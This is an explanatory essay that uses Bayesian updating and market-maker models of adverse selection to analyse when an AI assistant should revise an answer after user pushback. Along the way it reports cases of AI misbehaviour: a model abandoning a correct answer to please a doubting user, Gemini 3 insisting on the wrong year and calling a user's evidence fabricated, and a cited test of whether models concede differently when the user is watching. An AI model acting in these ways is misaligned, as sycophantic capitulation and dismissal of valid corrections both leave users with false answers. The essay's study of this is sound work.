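# When an AI assistant should change its answer after a user's confident pushback, and what market-making models say about it

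## What pushback is and how a belief should respond to it

Pushback is a user's statement that an AI assistant's answer is wrong, with or without a reason or an alternative answer. The assistant must infer how likely the user is to be right, because anyone can easily object, but some people who object are right. Since at least the 1980s, economists have studied a similar problem in markets where a dealer must decide what to infer about the price from a stranger's order. Their models give exact answers, but no published work appears to have applied them to pushback, so using them here needs its own justification.

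Suppose a user asks when a small town's railway station opened. The assistant answers 1874 and is 80% sure. The user replies, "No, that's wrong, I'm certain," but gives no reason or other date.

An informed user, a mistaken one and a misleading one can all type the same five words. The informed user might run the station's museum and have the opening-day poster on the wall. The mistaken user might have confused the station with the next one down the line and feel just as certain. The misleading user might know that 1874 is right and want the assistant to endorse a false date, say for a property listing.

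If the assistant gives way to a mistaken user, it loses a right answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly names Brendan Canty's occupation as musician, then changes its answer to poet when the user doubts it and asks whether it is sure. An assistant can also keep a wrong answer by holding firm against an informed user, as Google's Gemini 3 did in November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. Its pre-training data ran only through 2024, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, and it did not accept the date. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images, it dismissed them as fabrications and, in his words, "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it", as The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled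 After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* recounts.

A model should neither always hold to its answer nor always defer to the user. Caulfield, in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, points out that a model can't be guaranteed to correct every mistaken user, since the model is not always right. A model that always deferred would accept a user's false claim about Canty's profession.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

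An assistant needs a way to adjust its confidence by the right amount, which first requires defining what "80% sure" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out a view in which a probability can measure a degree of belief, and a rational believer keeps that degree in proportion to the total evidence. "Belief" here means the probability an assistant gives to a claim and implies nothing about its inner life. Updating means changing that probability in response to new information.

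The arithmetic is easier with odds than with probabilities. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. At 80%, the odds that the assistant's answer is right are 0.8 divided by 0.2, which is 4.

The evidence enters through a single number, the likelihood ratio. This is how many times more probable an observation is if the answer is wrong than if it is right:

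likelihood ratio = P(pushback, if the answer is wrong) ÷ P(pushback, if the answer is right)

Bayes' rule then reads:

odds that the answer is right after pushback = odds before ÷ likelihood ratio

The derivation starts with Bayes' rule. The probability that the answer is right, given the pushback, equals the prior probability that it is right, times the probability of pushback if it is right, divided by the overall probability of pushback. The same formula holds with "wrong" in place of "right". Dividing the first formula by the second cancels the overall probability of pushback, so nobody needs to know how common objections are. This version divides by the likelihood ratio, where textbooks usually multiply, because its ratio has the probability of pushback if the answer is wrong on top.

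For an assistant that starts at 80%, the rule gives:

| Likelihood ratio of the pushback | Odds that the answer is right | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 1/2 | 33% |

To illustrate the third row, suppose there are 1,000 conversations like the one about the station, with an assistant whose 80% confidence is accurate, so that it is right in 800 and wrong in 200. Suppose also that 5% of users would object in these words whatever the answer, and another 15% would object only if the answer were wrong. The right answers then draw 40 objections (5% of 800), and the wrong answers also draw 40 (20% of 200). After such an objection, the assistant should consider its answer as likely to be right as wrong. Of the 920 conversations without an objection, 760 contain a right answer, so when no one objects, the assistant's confidence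 should rise only slightly, to about 83%.

The 15% in this example are informed users, whose pushback depends on whether the answer is wrong. The 5% produce groundless pushback, which is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong. Groundless pushback alone has a ratio of 1 and should not change the assistant's confidence, however often it arrives. Mistaken users often belong in that group, but where a popular myth contradicts the truth, people object more to right answers than to wrong ones. The ratio then falls below 1, and pushback should make the assistant more confident. With a ratio of one half, its confidence rises from 80% to 89%.

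The assistant's initial confidence matters as much as the ratio. Pushback makes the answer more likely wrong than right only when the ratio exceeds the prior odds, which are 4 for an assistant at 80%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. An objection with a ratio of 4, enough to lower confidence in the station's date to 50%, takes an assistant from 99% to 96%. People underrate this effect in medicine as well. In a worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare, 0.5% of the people screened have a disease, and the test detects 99% of cases but gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy people. A positive result is about fifty times more likely for a sick person than for a healthy one, but a patient who gets one has only a 20% chance of having the disease.

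A user's tone, such as saying "I'm certain", matters only through the ratio, which is the product of two factors. The first is how much more often users object to wrong answers than to right ones. The second is how much more often those who object say they are certain when the answer is wrong than when it is right. If 60% say so in both cases, the second factor is 1 and the certainty adds nothing. If 60% say so when the answer is wrong and 30% when it is right, the factor is 2, and an objection worth 4 becomes one worth 8. The same calculation applies to capital letters, courtesy and a claimed doctorate. Knowing which figures are closer to the truth requires data on how users behave.

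A user who gives a reason provides different evidence from one who only denies the answer. In another of the examples from Ma and colleagues, a model credits "Violin Concerto No. 1" to Tchaikovsky, the user supplies a reference note on Max Bruch's Violin Concerto No. 1 in G minor, and the model switches to Bruch. Such a note should usually count for more than a bare denial, because a user with a false belief will find it harder to produce one. How much more depends on how easily a user could find such a note even if their answer were wrong. Prokofiev and Shostakovich also each wrote a first violin concerto, and a user could have quoted a note on either, so this note fits the question but doesn't quite settle it.

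Ma and colleagues describe the bare "are you sure?" as disagreement that supplies no new information. That is strictly true only if its ratio is exactly 1. This person read this answer and chose to object, which may be weak or fairly strong evidence depending on who tends to object. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, come closer to the Bayesian view. They treat a user's stated belief as information with little support behind it, and they describe sycophancy as giving that belief more weight than the evidence warrants. They also judge an update by what was available at the time, since credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. In the station example, if the ratio really is 4, an assistant that drops to 50% has done nothing wrong, even though its original answer will turn out to be right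 half the time.

In a real conversation, nobody gives the assistant a ratio, so Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether an update is warranted, without assuming that language models work this way. *BASIL* (2025) scores models against a Bayesian benchmark and reports cases of both over-updating and under-updating.

### Belief, statement and action

The phrase "changed its answer" can refer to a change in an assistant's belief, in what it tells the user, or in what it does next. Bayes' rule applies only to the belief. The other two depend on the belief but can change separately.

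In the station example, the assistant's confidence in 1874 can fall a long way without changing the date it should give. At 67%, it should still say 1874, perhaps adding that it is less sure than before. At 33%, the date is probably wrong, but 1874 may still be the best single guess, because the user named no other year and the remaining 67% is spread over dozens of them. The assistant could honestly reply, "I'd still say 1874, but I now doubt it," but not, "You're right, it was 1875."

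The gap can also go the other way, when an assistant concedes something in words that it would not concede if the user couldn't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues tested for this in four models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They gave the models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong suggestion. In one version they told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. The suggestion pulled answers towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both versions. This is decent evidence that the models were doing more than being polite. It is not conclusive, because the researchers also told the model in both versions that its score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed some of the motive to please that exists in an ordinary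 chat.

The harm an error would do should affect the assistant's action but not its belief. Suppose the assistant must either keep the date or drop it. It should keep the date when the odds that the date is right exceed the harm of keeping a wrong answer divided by the harm of dropping a right one. After pushback with a ratio of 2, the odds are 2 to 1, so the belief is 67% whatever the date is used for. For a pub quiz, where the two errors do about the same harm, the assistant should keep 1874. If the user is about to have the date cast in bronze, and a wrong plaque would do ten times the harm of a delay, the assistant should drop it.

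Often the assistant should check its answer before deciding whether to keep or drop it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) gives an example. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Wired asked ChatGPT about the raid, and ChatGPT flatly denied that it had happened. Two days after the attack, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that erratic decisions about when to search were more to blame than stale training data. The user in this case had not pushed back, only asked a question with a true premise, but a user's objection is also a good moment to search. For an assistant whose belief is at 50%, checking a railway timetable archive could shift that belief further than any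 amount of insisting by the user.

In the Gemini episode, the model came to treat its user as a trickster who fabricated evidence. Under that assumption, each new article was about as probable if the year was 2024 as if it was 2025, so every ratio was about 1 and no evidence the user supplied could help. A Google search, whose results the user did not control, eventually corrected the model's confusion.

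### The dealer's version of the problem

A market maker is a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell an asset at quoted prices. It buys at the bid and sells at the ask, which is higher. The station question can be put in these terms with an asset that pays $100 if the station opened in 1874 and nothing otherwise. A dealer who is 80% sure of the date values the asset at $80, and sets the bid below that and the ask above it.

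When a stranger sells to the dealer, the seller may be an informed trader, who knows or has good reason to think that the asset is worth less than the bid, or a noise trader, whose reasons have nothing to do with the asset's value, such as needing money to repair a roof. The dealer sees the order but not the reason for it. Informed traders sell only when they think the bid is too high, so the dealer tends to buy from them exactly when buying is a mistake. Economists call this adverse selection: those who choose to trade at the dealer's price may know more than the dealer does. *The Yes-Machine Problem* (ymdarake, 2026), a blog post about users who choose flattering chatbots, uses the term in a different sense.

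The dealer protects itself by treating each sale as slightly bad news about the asset and lowering its price. It keeps doing this throughout the order flow, the sequence of buy and sell orders it receives. How bad the news is depends on the mix of traders. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom turned this reasoning into an exact model in 1985.

The assistant is in much the same position as the dealer. Its 80% confidence corresponds to the price, the user's objection to a sell order, informed users to informed traders, and groundless pushback to noise traders' orders. Neither the dealer nor the assistant can tell what motivates the other party, but the proportions of each type are enough to determine the likelihood ratio. In the thousand imagined conversations, the 15% and the 5% lowered the assistant's confidence from 80% to 50%. A dealer who treated every seller as a noise trader would keep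 overpaying informed traders, while one who assumed every seller was an expert would lower the price even when someone was selling only to raise cash.

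## How a market maker learns from a single order

A dealer's spread is the gap between its bid and its ask. Part of the spread pays for staff, offices and the risk of holding stock. In 1971 Jack Treynor drew attention to another reason for it in *The Only Game in Town*, which he published in the Financial Analysts Journal under the pseudonym Walter Bagehot. A dealer loses money to customers who know more than it does, so it has to earn that money back from everyone else. Treynor argued that some investors overlooked the spread when they assumed that random trades win as often as they lose, and that trading on any information at all should therefore be profitable.

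Copeland and Galai turned this idea into a calculation in *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread* (1983). They treated a quote as a pair of options that the dealer writes. A bid of $72 gives any trader the right to sell at $72, an ask of $86 gives the right to buy at $86, and an informed trader will use whichever right is profitable. The dealer picks the spread that maximises its expected earnings from other customers minus its expected losses to informed ones. In their model, private information becomes public straight after each trade, so the dealer doesn't need to infer anything from the order.

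*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a market in which trading continues while private information stays private, so the dealer has to learn what it can from the orders.

### The price a dealer will not regret

In the 1985 model, the dealer posts a bid and an ask. One anonymous customer then arrives, sees both prices, and buys one unit, sells one unit or leaves. The dealer may change its prices before the next customer arrives. Because every order is for one unit, the dealer learns nothing from an order's size, unlike in the model Albert Kyle published the same year.

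The model must include noise traders as well as informed ones, because if everyone traded only on information, the dealer would set a spread so wide that nobody traded. The dealer has no costs, never runs out of cash or stock, and doesn't mind risk. It expects to break even on each purchase and sale, because a rival would beat any price that left a profit. It also knows the statistical pattern in which informed and noise traders arrive.

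The asset from the station example, which pays $100 if the station opened in 1874, shows how these assumptions affect the price. Suppose the dealer handles 1,000 such assets, each tied to a different question, and is rightly 80% sure that each will pay. Then 800 will pay $100 and 200 will pay nothing. One customer comes for each asset. Of these customers, 20% know the right answer and the other 80% are noise traders, who buy or sell with equal probability.

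The 800 noise traders sell the dealer 400 assets, 320 of which will pay. The 200 informed traders sell only worthless assets, which adds another 40. The dealer ends up with 440 assets, of which 320 pay $100, so they are worth $72.73 each on average.

If the dealer had bid $80, its valuation before anyone arrived, it would have paid $35,200 for assets worth $32,000. At a bid of $72.73 it breaks even, because it loses $2,909 to the 40 informed sellers and gains the same from the 400 noise traders, who each sell for $7.27 less than their assets' average value. Any lower bid would be profitable, so a rival would outbid it.

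The bid therefore equals what the dealer will believe the asset is worth after someone sells at that price. The ask likewise equals the dealer's belief after a purchase. Customers buy 560 of the assets, 480 of which pay $100, so the ask is $85.71. Both prices are no-regret quotes, meaning that each already equals what the dealer will believe after someone trades at it. The lecture notes *Informational model of the bid-ask spread with learning* use the term "regret free price".

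A dealer can still lose money at such a price. If it buys at $72.73 and the asset turns out to be worthless, it loses $72.73. But the price already accounted for what the dealer could infer from the customer's decision to sell, so that decision alone gives the dealer no reason to regret what it paid.

Before the customer acts, the dealer works out what to believe about the asset's value if the customer buys and if the customer sells. An assistant could likewise decide, as it gives an answer, how confident it would be if the user agreed and if the user objected without explanation. The user's confidence or annoyance would then change the planned response only if it was itself evidence about whether the answer was correct.

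### From a sale to an objection

The likelihood ratio of a sale depends on two quantities. Let μ be the share of informed traders and ν the probability that a noise trader sells. Das, in *A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model*, gives the probability of a sale in each case, here in different letters:

P(sale, if the asset is worth less than the bid) = μ + (1 − μ)ν

P(sale, if it is worth more) = (1 − μ)ν

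If the asset is worth less than the bid, every informed trader sells, and so does a fraction ν of the rest. If it is worth more, only noise traders sell. Dividing the upper line by the lower gives:

likelihood ratio = 1 + μ ÷ ((1 − μ)ν)

No published source applies this formula to pushback, so the translation needs its own assumptions. Here μ is the share of informed users, and ν is the rate of groundless pushback, the fraction of all other users who object whatever the answer. Informed users object to every wrong answer and never to a right one. Anything other than pushback, including silence, counts as agreement. Under these assumptions, the sale formula applies to pushback unchanged.

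A user's agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1 + μ ÷ ((1 − μ)(1 − ν)), because an informed user always accepts a right answer, while other users accept any answer with probability 1 − ν.

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 1/2, both factors are 1.5. An assistant that is 80% sure starts with odds of 4. Pushback lowers them to 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.67, a belief of 73%, and agreement raises them to 4 × 1.5 = 6, a belief of 86%. These two beliefs are the dealer's bid and ask, expressed as percentages. Glosten and Milgrom note that the spread measures how far a dealer revises its belief after a trade. When informed traders are rare, the spread is narrow and each order changes the belief slightly.

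Pushback should flip the answer, in the sense of making it more likely wrong than right, when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds. For ν = 1/2 the ratio simplifies to (1 + μ) ÷ (1 − μ). If p is the assistant's prior belief, the condition is:

(1 + μ) ÷ (1 − μ) > p ÷ (1 − p), which rearranges to μ > 2p − 1

Suppose half of uninformed users object at random. If an assistant is 80% confident in its answer, a single objection that gives no reasons should change that answer only if more than 60% of users are informed. At 95% confidence the threshold rises to 90%, so an assistant that abandons a 95% answer whenever someone objects is acting as if nine in ten users knew the truth.

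That proviso matters a good deal. A rate of one half makes sense in a market, where some people need cash and others have cash to invest. Nothing comparable makes half of all uninformed users object to an answer. For any ν, the flip condition is:

μ ÷ (1 − μ) > ν(2p − 1) ÷ (1 − p)

In the thousand station conversations, 15% of users were informed, and another 5%, or one in 17 of the uninformed, objected whether or not the answer was right. The formula again gives a ratio of 4, and the flip threshold at 80% confidence falls from 60% to 15%. When uninformed users rarely object, even a small informed minority accounts for most of the objections to wrong answers.

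### Informed users who are sometimes wrong

Real experts make mistakes, and the formula can allow for them. Suppose that an informed user judges correctly with probability q whether the answer is right or wrong, and objects whenever it seems wrong. Then:

likelihood ratio = (μq + (1 − μ)ν) ÷ (μ(1 − q) + (1 − μ)ν)

The new term in the denominator, μ(1 − q), stands for informed users who object to a right answer by mistake. When ν = 1/2, allowing for these mistakes is equivalent to replacing μ with μ(2q − 1) in the original formula. If 20% of users are informed and they are right 80% of the time, they have the same effect as 12% who are never wrong. Pushback then lowers the assistant's confidence in its answer from 80% to 76%, rather than to the 73% it would reach if all the informed users were always right.

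The same formula sets a stricter limit. The ratio is highest, at q ÷ (1 − q), when every user is informed, and adding groundless objections pulls it closer to 1. A single unexplained objection can therefore flip the answer only if q is greater than p, meaning that informed users are right more often than the assistant expects to be. For example, if informed users are right 90% of the time on some kind of question, one unexplained objection should not flip an answer that deserves 95% confidence, whatever the mix of users.

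This limit assumes that informed users are equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, but many people speak up only when they are sure. If informed users object to 60% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, they are 30 times as likely to object when the answer is wrong. That is enough to overturn an answer the assistant was 95% sure of, if groundless pushback is rare.

How often informed people err also depends on the question. In Das's model, an informed trader sees the asset's value with some random error and sells if this estimate is below the bid. Mistakes are common when the true value is close to the bid and rare when it is far away. Similarly, a town's resident could reliably reject a population figure that was ten times too high, but not one that was 3% off. The ratio for a resident's objection should therefore be larger when the answer, if wrong, would be far off.

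A population with a few experts can produce the same ratio as one in which everyone is slightly knowledgeable. With ν = 1/2, the ratio is 1.5 if 20% of users are never wrong, and also if every user is right 60% of the time. A single objection therefore carries the same weight in either population.

*How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) compares two accounts of what happens to prices after a trade. In the account behind the Glosten–Milgrom model (1985), a few well-informed trades correctly predict large price moves, and the rest have no effect on the price. In the other, all trades are weakly informed or uninformed, but each one moves the price a little. Within a day, the data for liquid stocks such as France Telecom fit the second account much better, with no visible group of trades that predicted large moves. This counts against the Glosten–Milgrom model as a description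 of who trades on a stock exchange, at least over short periods. The model's arithmetic is still correct for a dealer who has the right probabilities.

### Beliefs over many orders

Glosten and Milgrom prove that the prices at which trades take place form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. The assistant's belief in the 80% example has the same property. Pushback arrives in 44% of conversations and lowers the belief to 72.7%, while agreement arrives in 56% and raises it to 85.7%, so the expected belief is 0.44 × 72.7% + 0.56 × 85.7% = 80%. The two moves can differ in size. In the thousand station conversations, 8% of users objected and lowered the assistant's belief by 30 points, while the other 92% raised it by less than 3 points, and the average was still 80%.

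If an assistant can foresee that hearing from the user will, on average, lower its confidence, it already has grounds to lower it. We can therefore test whether a language model's revisions are coherent by checking whether their average direction is predictable.

A belief that follows a martingale can still move toward the truth. In the 80% example, if the answer is right, 60% of users agree and the assistant's expected belief rises to 80.5%. If the answer is wrong, 60% object and the expected belief falls to 77.9%. The assistant doesn't know which case it is in, so it weights them by its 80% confidence, and its expected belief stays at 80%.

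The proof holds only if the dealer uses correct probabilities and charges no more than it needs to cover adverse selection. Suppose each trade also costs the dealer a fixed sum, which it adds to the ask and subtracts from the bid. When a customer sells, the price is then below the dealer's revised estimate of the asset's value, so the next price tends to be higher. Prices bounce between bid and ask, and an observer can partly predict them, although the dealer's estimates are still a martingale.

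The same property limits how much a belief should move in total. Successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so the squares of the changes add up, on average, to no more than the variance of the asset's value. Glosten and Milgrom use this to show that spreads must shrink as trades accumulate. For a claim with a probability of 80%, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If a belief fell from 80% to 20% and then returned to 80%, its squared changes would total 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. An assistant that updates correctly may make such a swing in an unusual conversation, but it can't do so routinely.

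Given enough trades, the dealer's valuation and the informed traders' valuations converge, at a speed that depends heavily on μ. Suppose an answer is right, the assistant starts out 80% confident in it, and separate users respond one after another, with μ = 0.2 and ν = 1/2. Each agreement multiplies the odds that it is right by 1.5 and each objection divides them by 1.5, so the assistant reaches 99% once agreements outnumber objections by eight, which takes 40 users on average. With μ = 0.1 it takes 160. Glosten and Milgrom find the same pattern in an example with two possible values and noise traders who trade at any price. When informed traders are few in that example, doubling their share roughly doubles the spread at a given belief and cuts the time to learn the truth to a quarter.

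Informed traders cost the dealer money, but their orders also give it information. In the market simulated in *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), informed orders hurt dealers most when there was little informed trading, because dealers lost money without learning much. Dealers' profits tended to rise as informed trading increased, with some dips.

The convergence proof assumes that trade stays reasonably balanced, meaning the probability of the next trade being a purchase never approaches 0 or 1. If nearly everyone buys regardless of the asset's value, another purchase reveals almost nothing about that value. The calculation with 40 users also assumes that their responses are independent, so it would not apply to 40 messages from one user.

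The asset's value must also stay fixed. In Roşu (2022), *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*, it changes at random while trading goes on, so the dealer never finishes learning. In the long run, the spread settles at a width that does not depend on the share of informed traders, because two effects cancel exactly. When informed traders are rare, an order is less likely to come from one of them, but the dealer's price is also likely to be further from the truth, so an informed order would imply a larger error. The question of who holds a certain office is closer to Roşu's case than to the question of when the station opened, because past agreement counts for less once the facts may have changed.

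### When the market shuts down

Sometimes the dealer can't break even at any price. Glosten and Milgrom give an example with an asset worth either $1 or $11, where 30% of customers are informed. In this example, each noise trader has a maximum price they would pay, and these maximums are spread evenly between zero and twice the asset's expected value. Suppose the asset has a 20% chance of being worth $11, so its expected value is $3.

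Suppose that 700 of 1,000 customers are noise traders and 300 are informed. At an ask of $4.50, a quarter of the noise traders would buy, and the dealer would earn $1.50 on each of those 175 sales, or $262.50. The informed customers buy only when the asset is worth $11, which makes 60 purchases at a loss to the dealer of $6.50 each, or $390. A higher ask drives away more noise traders, a lower one increases the loss on each informed purchase, and every ask that any noise trader would accept loses money. The dealer therefore stops selling. It can still buy, because in this example the noise traders' willingness to sell responds less sharply to the price.

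A market that shuts down completely tends to stay shut. The dealer stopped trading because it knew too little, and without trades it learns nothing more. Trading resumes only when the informed traders leave or their information comes out some other way.

All this depends on noise traders refusing to trade at a bad price. Glosten and Milgrom show that if noise traders will trade at any price, the market never closes, because the dealer can always widen the spread until its gains from them cover its losses to informed traders. The pushback formula corresponds to this case because it treats ν as a fixed rate, so it always gives an answer.

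A dealer needs noise traders to pay for its losses to informed ones, but an assistant has no such need for groundless objectors. If they did leave, ν would fall and the remaining pushback would become more informative. It would be more worrying if informed users stopped objecting, perhaps because the assistant never changes its answer. The assistant would then lose the evidence that could have corrected it.

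### Why the dealer must know the mix

Every number so far has depended on μ and ν, which the dealer in these examples simply knows. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* calls the assumption that it knows the share of informed traders "not necessarily very realistic". The stakes are high, as the belief of an assistant that starts at 80% and receives one bare objection shows:

| Share of informed users (μ) | Half of the others object (ν = 50%) | A tenth object (ν = 10%) | One in fifty objects (ν = 2%) |
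|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% | 72% | 52% |
| 20% | 73% | 53% | 23% |
| 50% | 57% | 27% | 7% |

The same objection could justify almost no change or a near-complete reversal, depending on who uses the assistant and what makes them object. Those are factual questions, so we can't determine which cell of this table applies from Bayes' rule alone. The rate of groundless pushback matters about as much as the share of experts, though it is easier to overlook.

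A dealer that misjudges what share of its customers are informed loses money or customers. If the dealer with the 1,000 assets believed that 5% of its customers were informed when the true figure was 20%, it would bid $78.35 instead of $72.73 and lose about $2,500 on its 440 purchases. If it overestimated the share, it would bid too low and lose its customers to a rival.

For one order, if ν is known, the dealer needs only the average of the possible values of μ, because both sale probabilities are linear in μ. With ν = 1/2, an assistant that thinks the share of informed users is equally likely to be 5% or 50% should treat it as 27.5% and lower its confidence in its answer from 80% to 69%. This works as long as the share of informed users is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

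If a market maker is unsure about the mix of traders, each order in a series is evidence about the traders as well as the asset. Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, explains that dealers who are unsure how good their customers' information is may change their prices very little in response to orders. Traders may then start to herd, copying earlier trades and ignoring their own information. This can't happen in the basic model with two possible values, because the price already reflects all past orders and an informed trader still gains by acting on private information. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, show that herding becomes possible when the market is also unsure whether there has been any news. Even then, herding need not distort prices, because the market gives less weight to trades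 made during it.

Later work has tried to do without a known mix of traders. Das's dealer learns the value of the asset from orders, but its update rule still includes the share of informed traders as an input. *ZeroSwap* (2023), written for automated digital-asset exchanges, presents an algorithm that needs no model of the traders. It adjusts prices from trading data so that profits from noise traders balance losses to informed traders, without access to the asset's price elsewhere. An assistant has no such profits and losses to balance, so it needs estimates of μ and ν from data on which answers users object to and how often those answers are wrong.

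## Loud and repeated objections

In the Glosten–Milgrom model, all orders are the same size, but objections differ in strength and number. One user mildly asks whether 1874 is right, another writes that it is definitely wrong, and a third writes that it is definitely wrong five times. Economists have also modelled markets where orders vary in size and arrive in sequence, and these models help show whether emphasis or repetition should make the assistant more willing to change its answer.

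### Why a large sale can be worse news

Dealers tend to pay less per share for a large block of stock than for a small one. One explanation is that a dealer who takes on more stock than it wants needs compensation for the risk of holding it. Easley and O'Hara (1987), in *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets*, offered another. A trader who knows that an asset is worth less than the bid makes money on every unit sold, and so prefers to sell more at any given price. The amount an uninformed trader sells depends instead on needs such as raising cash. A large sale is therefore more likely than a small one to come from an informed trader.

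Their dealer accepts sales of two sizes. Let δ be the probability, before anyone trades, that the asset's value is low. As in the previous section, μ is the share of trades that come from informed traders. X is the fraction of uninformed traders who place large sales. If informed sellers always choose the large size, the dealer's updating formula is:

P(low value, after a large sale) = δ × (μ + (1 − μ)X) ÷ (δμ + (1 − μ)X)

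Of the same 1,000 station-type assets, 200 are worthless, so δ is 20%. If μ is also 20% and X is a quarter, 40 of the 200 customers trading worthless assets are informed, and all 40 place large sales. A quarter of the other 160 do the same, for a total of 80 large sales. Among the 800 good assets, the informed customers buy, and a quarter of the 640 uninformed customers place large sales, which adds 160. Since 80 of the 240 large sales involve a worthless asset, a large sale raises the probability of a low value from 20% to 33%. Only uninformed traders place small sales, and they sell good and bad assets at the same rate, so a small sale leaves the probability at 20%.

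In the terms used for pushback, a large sale has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a small one has a ratio of 1. The previous section's formula, 1 + μ ÷ ((1 − μ)ν), also gives 2 for a large sale when ν is replaced by the rate of groundless large sales.

The assumption that informed sellers avoid small sales needs checking, because the dealer pays $80 a unit for a small sale and only $66.67 for a large one. An informed seller whose asset is worthless earns the price times the quantity, and so does at least as well with the large sale if it is at least 1.2 times as big. The general condition is:

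large size ÷ small size ≥ 1 + δμ ÷ ((1 − μ)X)

In what Easley and O'Hara call a separating equilibrium, informed traders place only large orders, and adverse selection doesn't affect the price of small ones. This equilibrium is more likely when large orders are much bigger than small ones, when many uninformed traders also place large orders, or when informed trading is rare.

If the condition fails, informed traders use both sizes, which is called a pooling equilibrium. Suppose the large order is 10% bigger than the small one, and another quarter of uninformed traders place small sales. About 24% of informed sellers then choose the small size, the share that makes the two sizes equally profitable. The dealer bids $76.36 for a small sale and $69.42 for a large one, because both lower the dealer's estimate of the asset's value and the large sale lowers it more.

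If an emphatic objection corresponds to a large sale and a mild one to a small sale, an assistant should ignore mild objections in the separating case and give them some weight in the pooling case. But informed traders choose large orders because each extra unit earns them money. That reason does not carry over to users, who gain nothing comparable by adding "I'm certain". Whether such a claim is credible when the user has no stake is a separate question.

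Without that reason, emphasis could make an objection either stronger or weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose 20% of users are informed and a tenth of the others object whatever the answer. Before tone is considered, an objection has a ratio of 3.5. Now suppose 60% of the groundless objectors sound certain, but only 30% of the informed ones do. If the assistant starts at 80% confidence, an emphatic objection has a ratio of 2.25 and should lower its confidence to 64%, while a mild one has a ratio of about 5.4 and should lower it to 43%.

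### Whether anyone could know better

Easley and O'Hara's dealer doesn't know who is informed or whether any private information exists. The share μ is therefore α, the probability that private information exists, multiplied by the share of trades that informed traders make when it does. In the example above, the 20% could come from a 40% chance that private information exists, with informed traders making half of the trades when it does.

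The price after the first trade depends only on the product of the two numbers, but later prices depend on each number separately. Suppose a small trade follows the large sale. A dealer who is sure that private information exists learns nothing from the small trade, and the price stays at $66.67. A dealer who thought there was only a 40% chance of private information now thinks it less likely, since informed traders would have placed large orders. The earlier large sale then seems more likely to have come from someone raising cash, and the price recovers to $71.79. Easley and O'Hara use this to explain why prices partly recover after large block sales.

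A run of small trades also reduces the effect of a later large one. After three small trades in a row, the probability that private information exists falls from 40% to 8%, and a large sale then lowers the price from $80 to only $77.52. An assistant's developer could reason the same way across conversations. If many users have seen the 1874 date and none has objected strongly, one strong objection should count for less, provided some of the earlier users would have known if the date was wrong.

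For a single conversation, α is the probability that users could know something about the question that the assistant doesn't. It varies widely between questions, and the table's values of α are only illustrative. The table keeps the other numbers the same. Half of users are informed when anyone can be, and a quarter of uninformed users object emphatically.

| What the assistant is 80% sure of | α | Its confidence after an emphatic objection |
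|---|---|---|
| Which version of a program the user has installed | 100% | 44% |
| The year the station opened | 40% | 67% |
| That it will be dry in the town on this date next year | 2% | 79% |

The question of what year it is, which Gemini 3 disputed with Karpathy, belongs in the top row. An assistant can often roughly estimate α before anyone objects by considering whether the question concerns the user's own life or files, and whether the answer could have changed since the assistant's training data ended.

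### Prices that move in proportion to the order

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, allows orders of any size. The simplest version has one auction. An insider knows the asset's true value v and chooses a quantity x to buy, or to sell if x is negative. Noise traders together buy or sell a random quantity u, which is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Before the auction, market makers believe v is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation s. They then see only the total, x + u, and set the price equal to the value they expect given that total.

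The equilibrium price is a straight-line function of the total order:

price = p₀ + λ(x + u), where λ = s ÷ (2σ)

The number λ is the price impact, the amount by which each extra share moves the price. The λ above is the only value that meets two requirements. First, the insider must maximize expected profit, which is (v − p₀ − λx) on each of x shares, so the insider trades x = (v − p₀) ÷ 2λ. Second, the market makers, who know the insider chooses x this way, must set λ to the slope that best predicts v from the total order.

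Suppose p₀ is $80, s is $10 and σ is 1,000 shares, so λ is half a cent per share. If the asset is really worth $70, the insider sells 1,000 shares, and the price falls on average to $75, halfway to its real value. Selling more would lower the insider's expected profit by pushing the price down too far. The noise traders provide what Kyle calls camouflage. If they happen to buy 1,000 shares in the same auction, the total is zero and the price stays at $80. If noise trading doubles, each share moves the price half as much, so the insider sells twice as many shares, makes twice the profit and reveals no more than before.

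On average, the price reflects half of the insider's private information, in the sense that the variance of the market makers' error halves. In the example, their typical error falls from $10 to about $7.

An assistant faces a similar problem if a user's tone reflects both knowledge and temperament. The more the tone varies for reasons unrelated to the truth, the less weight the assistant should give to each increase in emphasis. For example, a fourth exclamation mark means little if the user ends every sentence with three. The insider's strategy of holding back is less relevant here, because insiders hold back to avoid a price change that would cost them money, whereas a user with a genuine correction normally wants the assistant to accept it.

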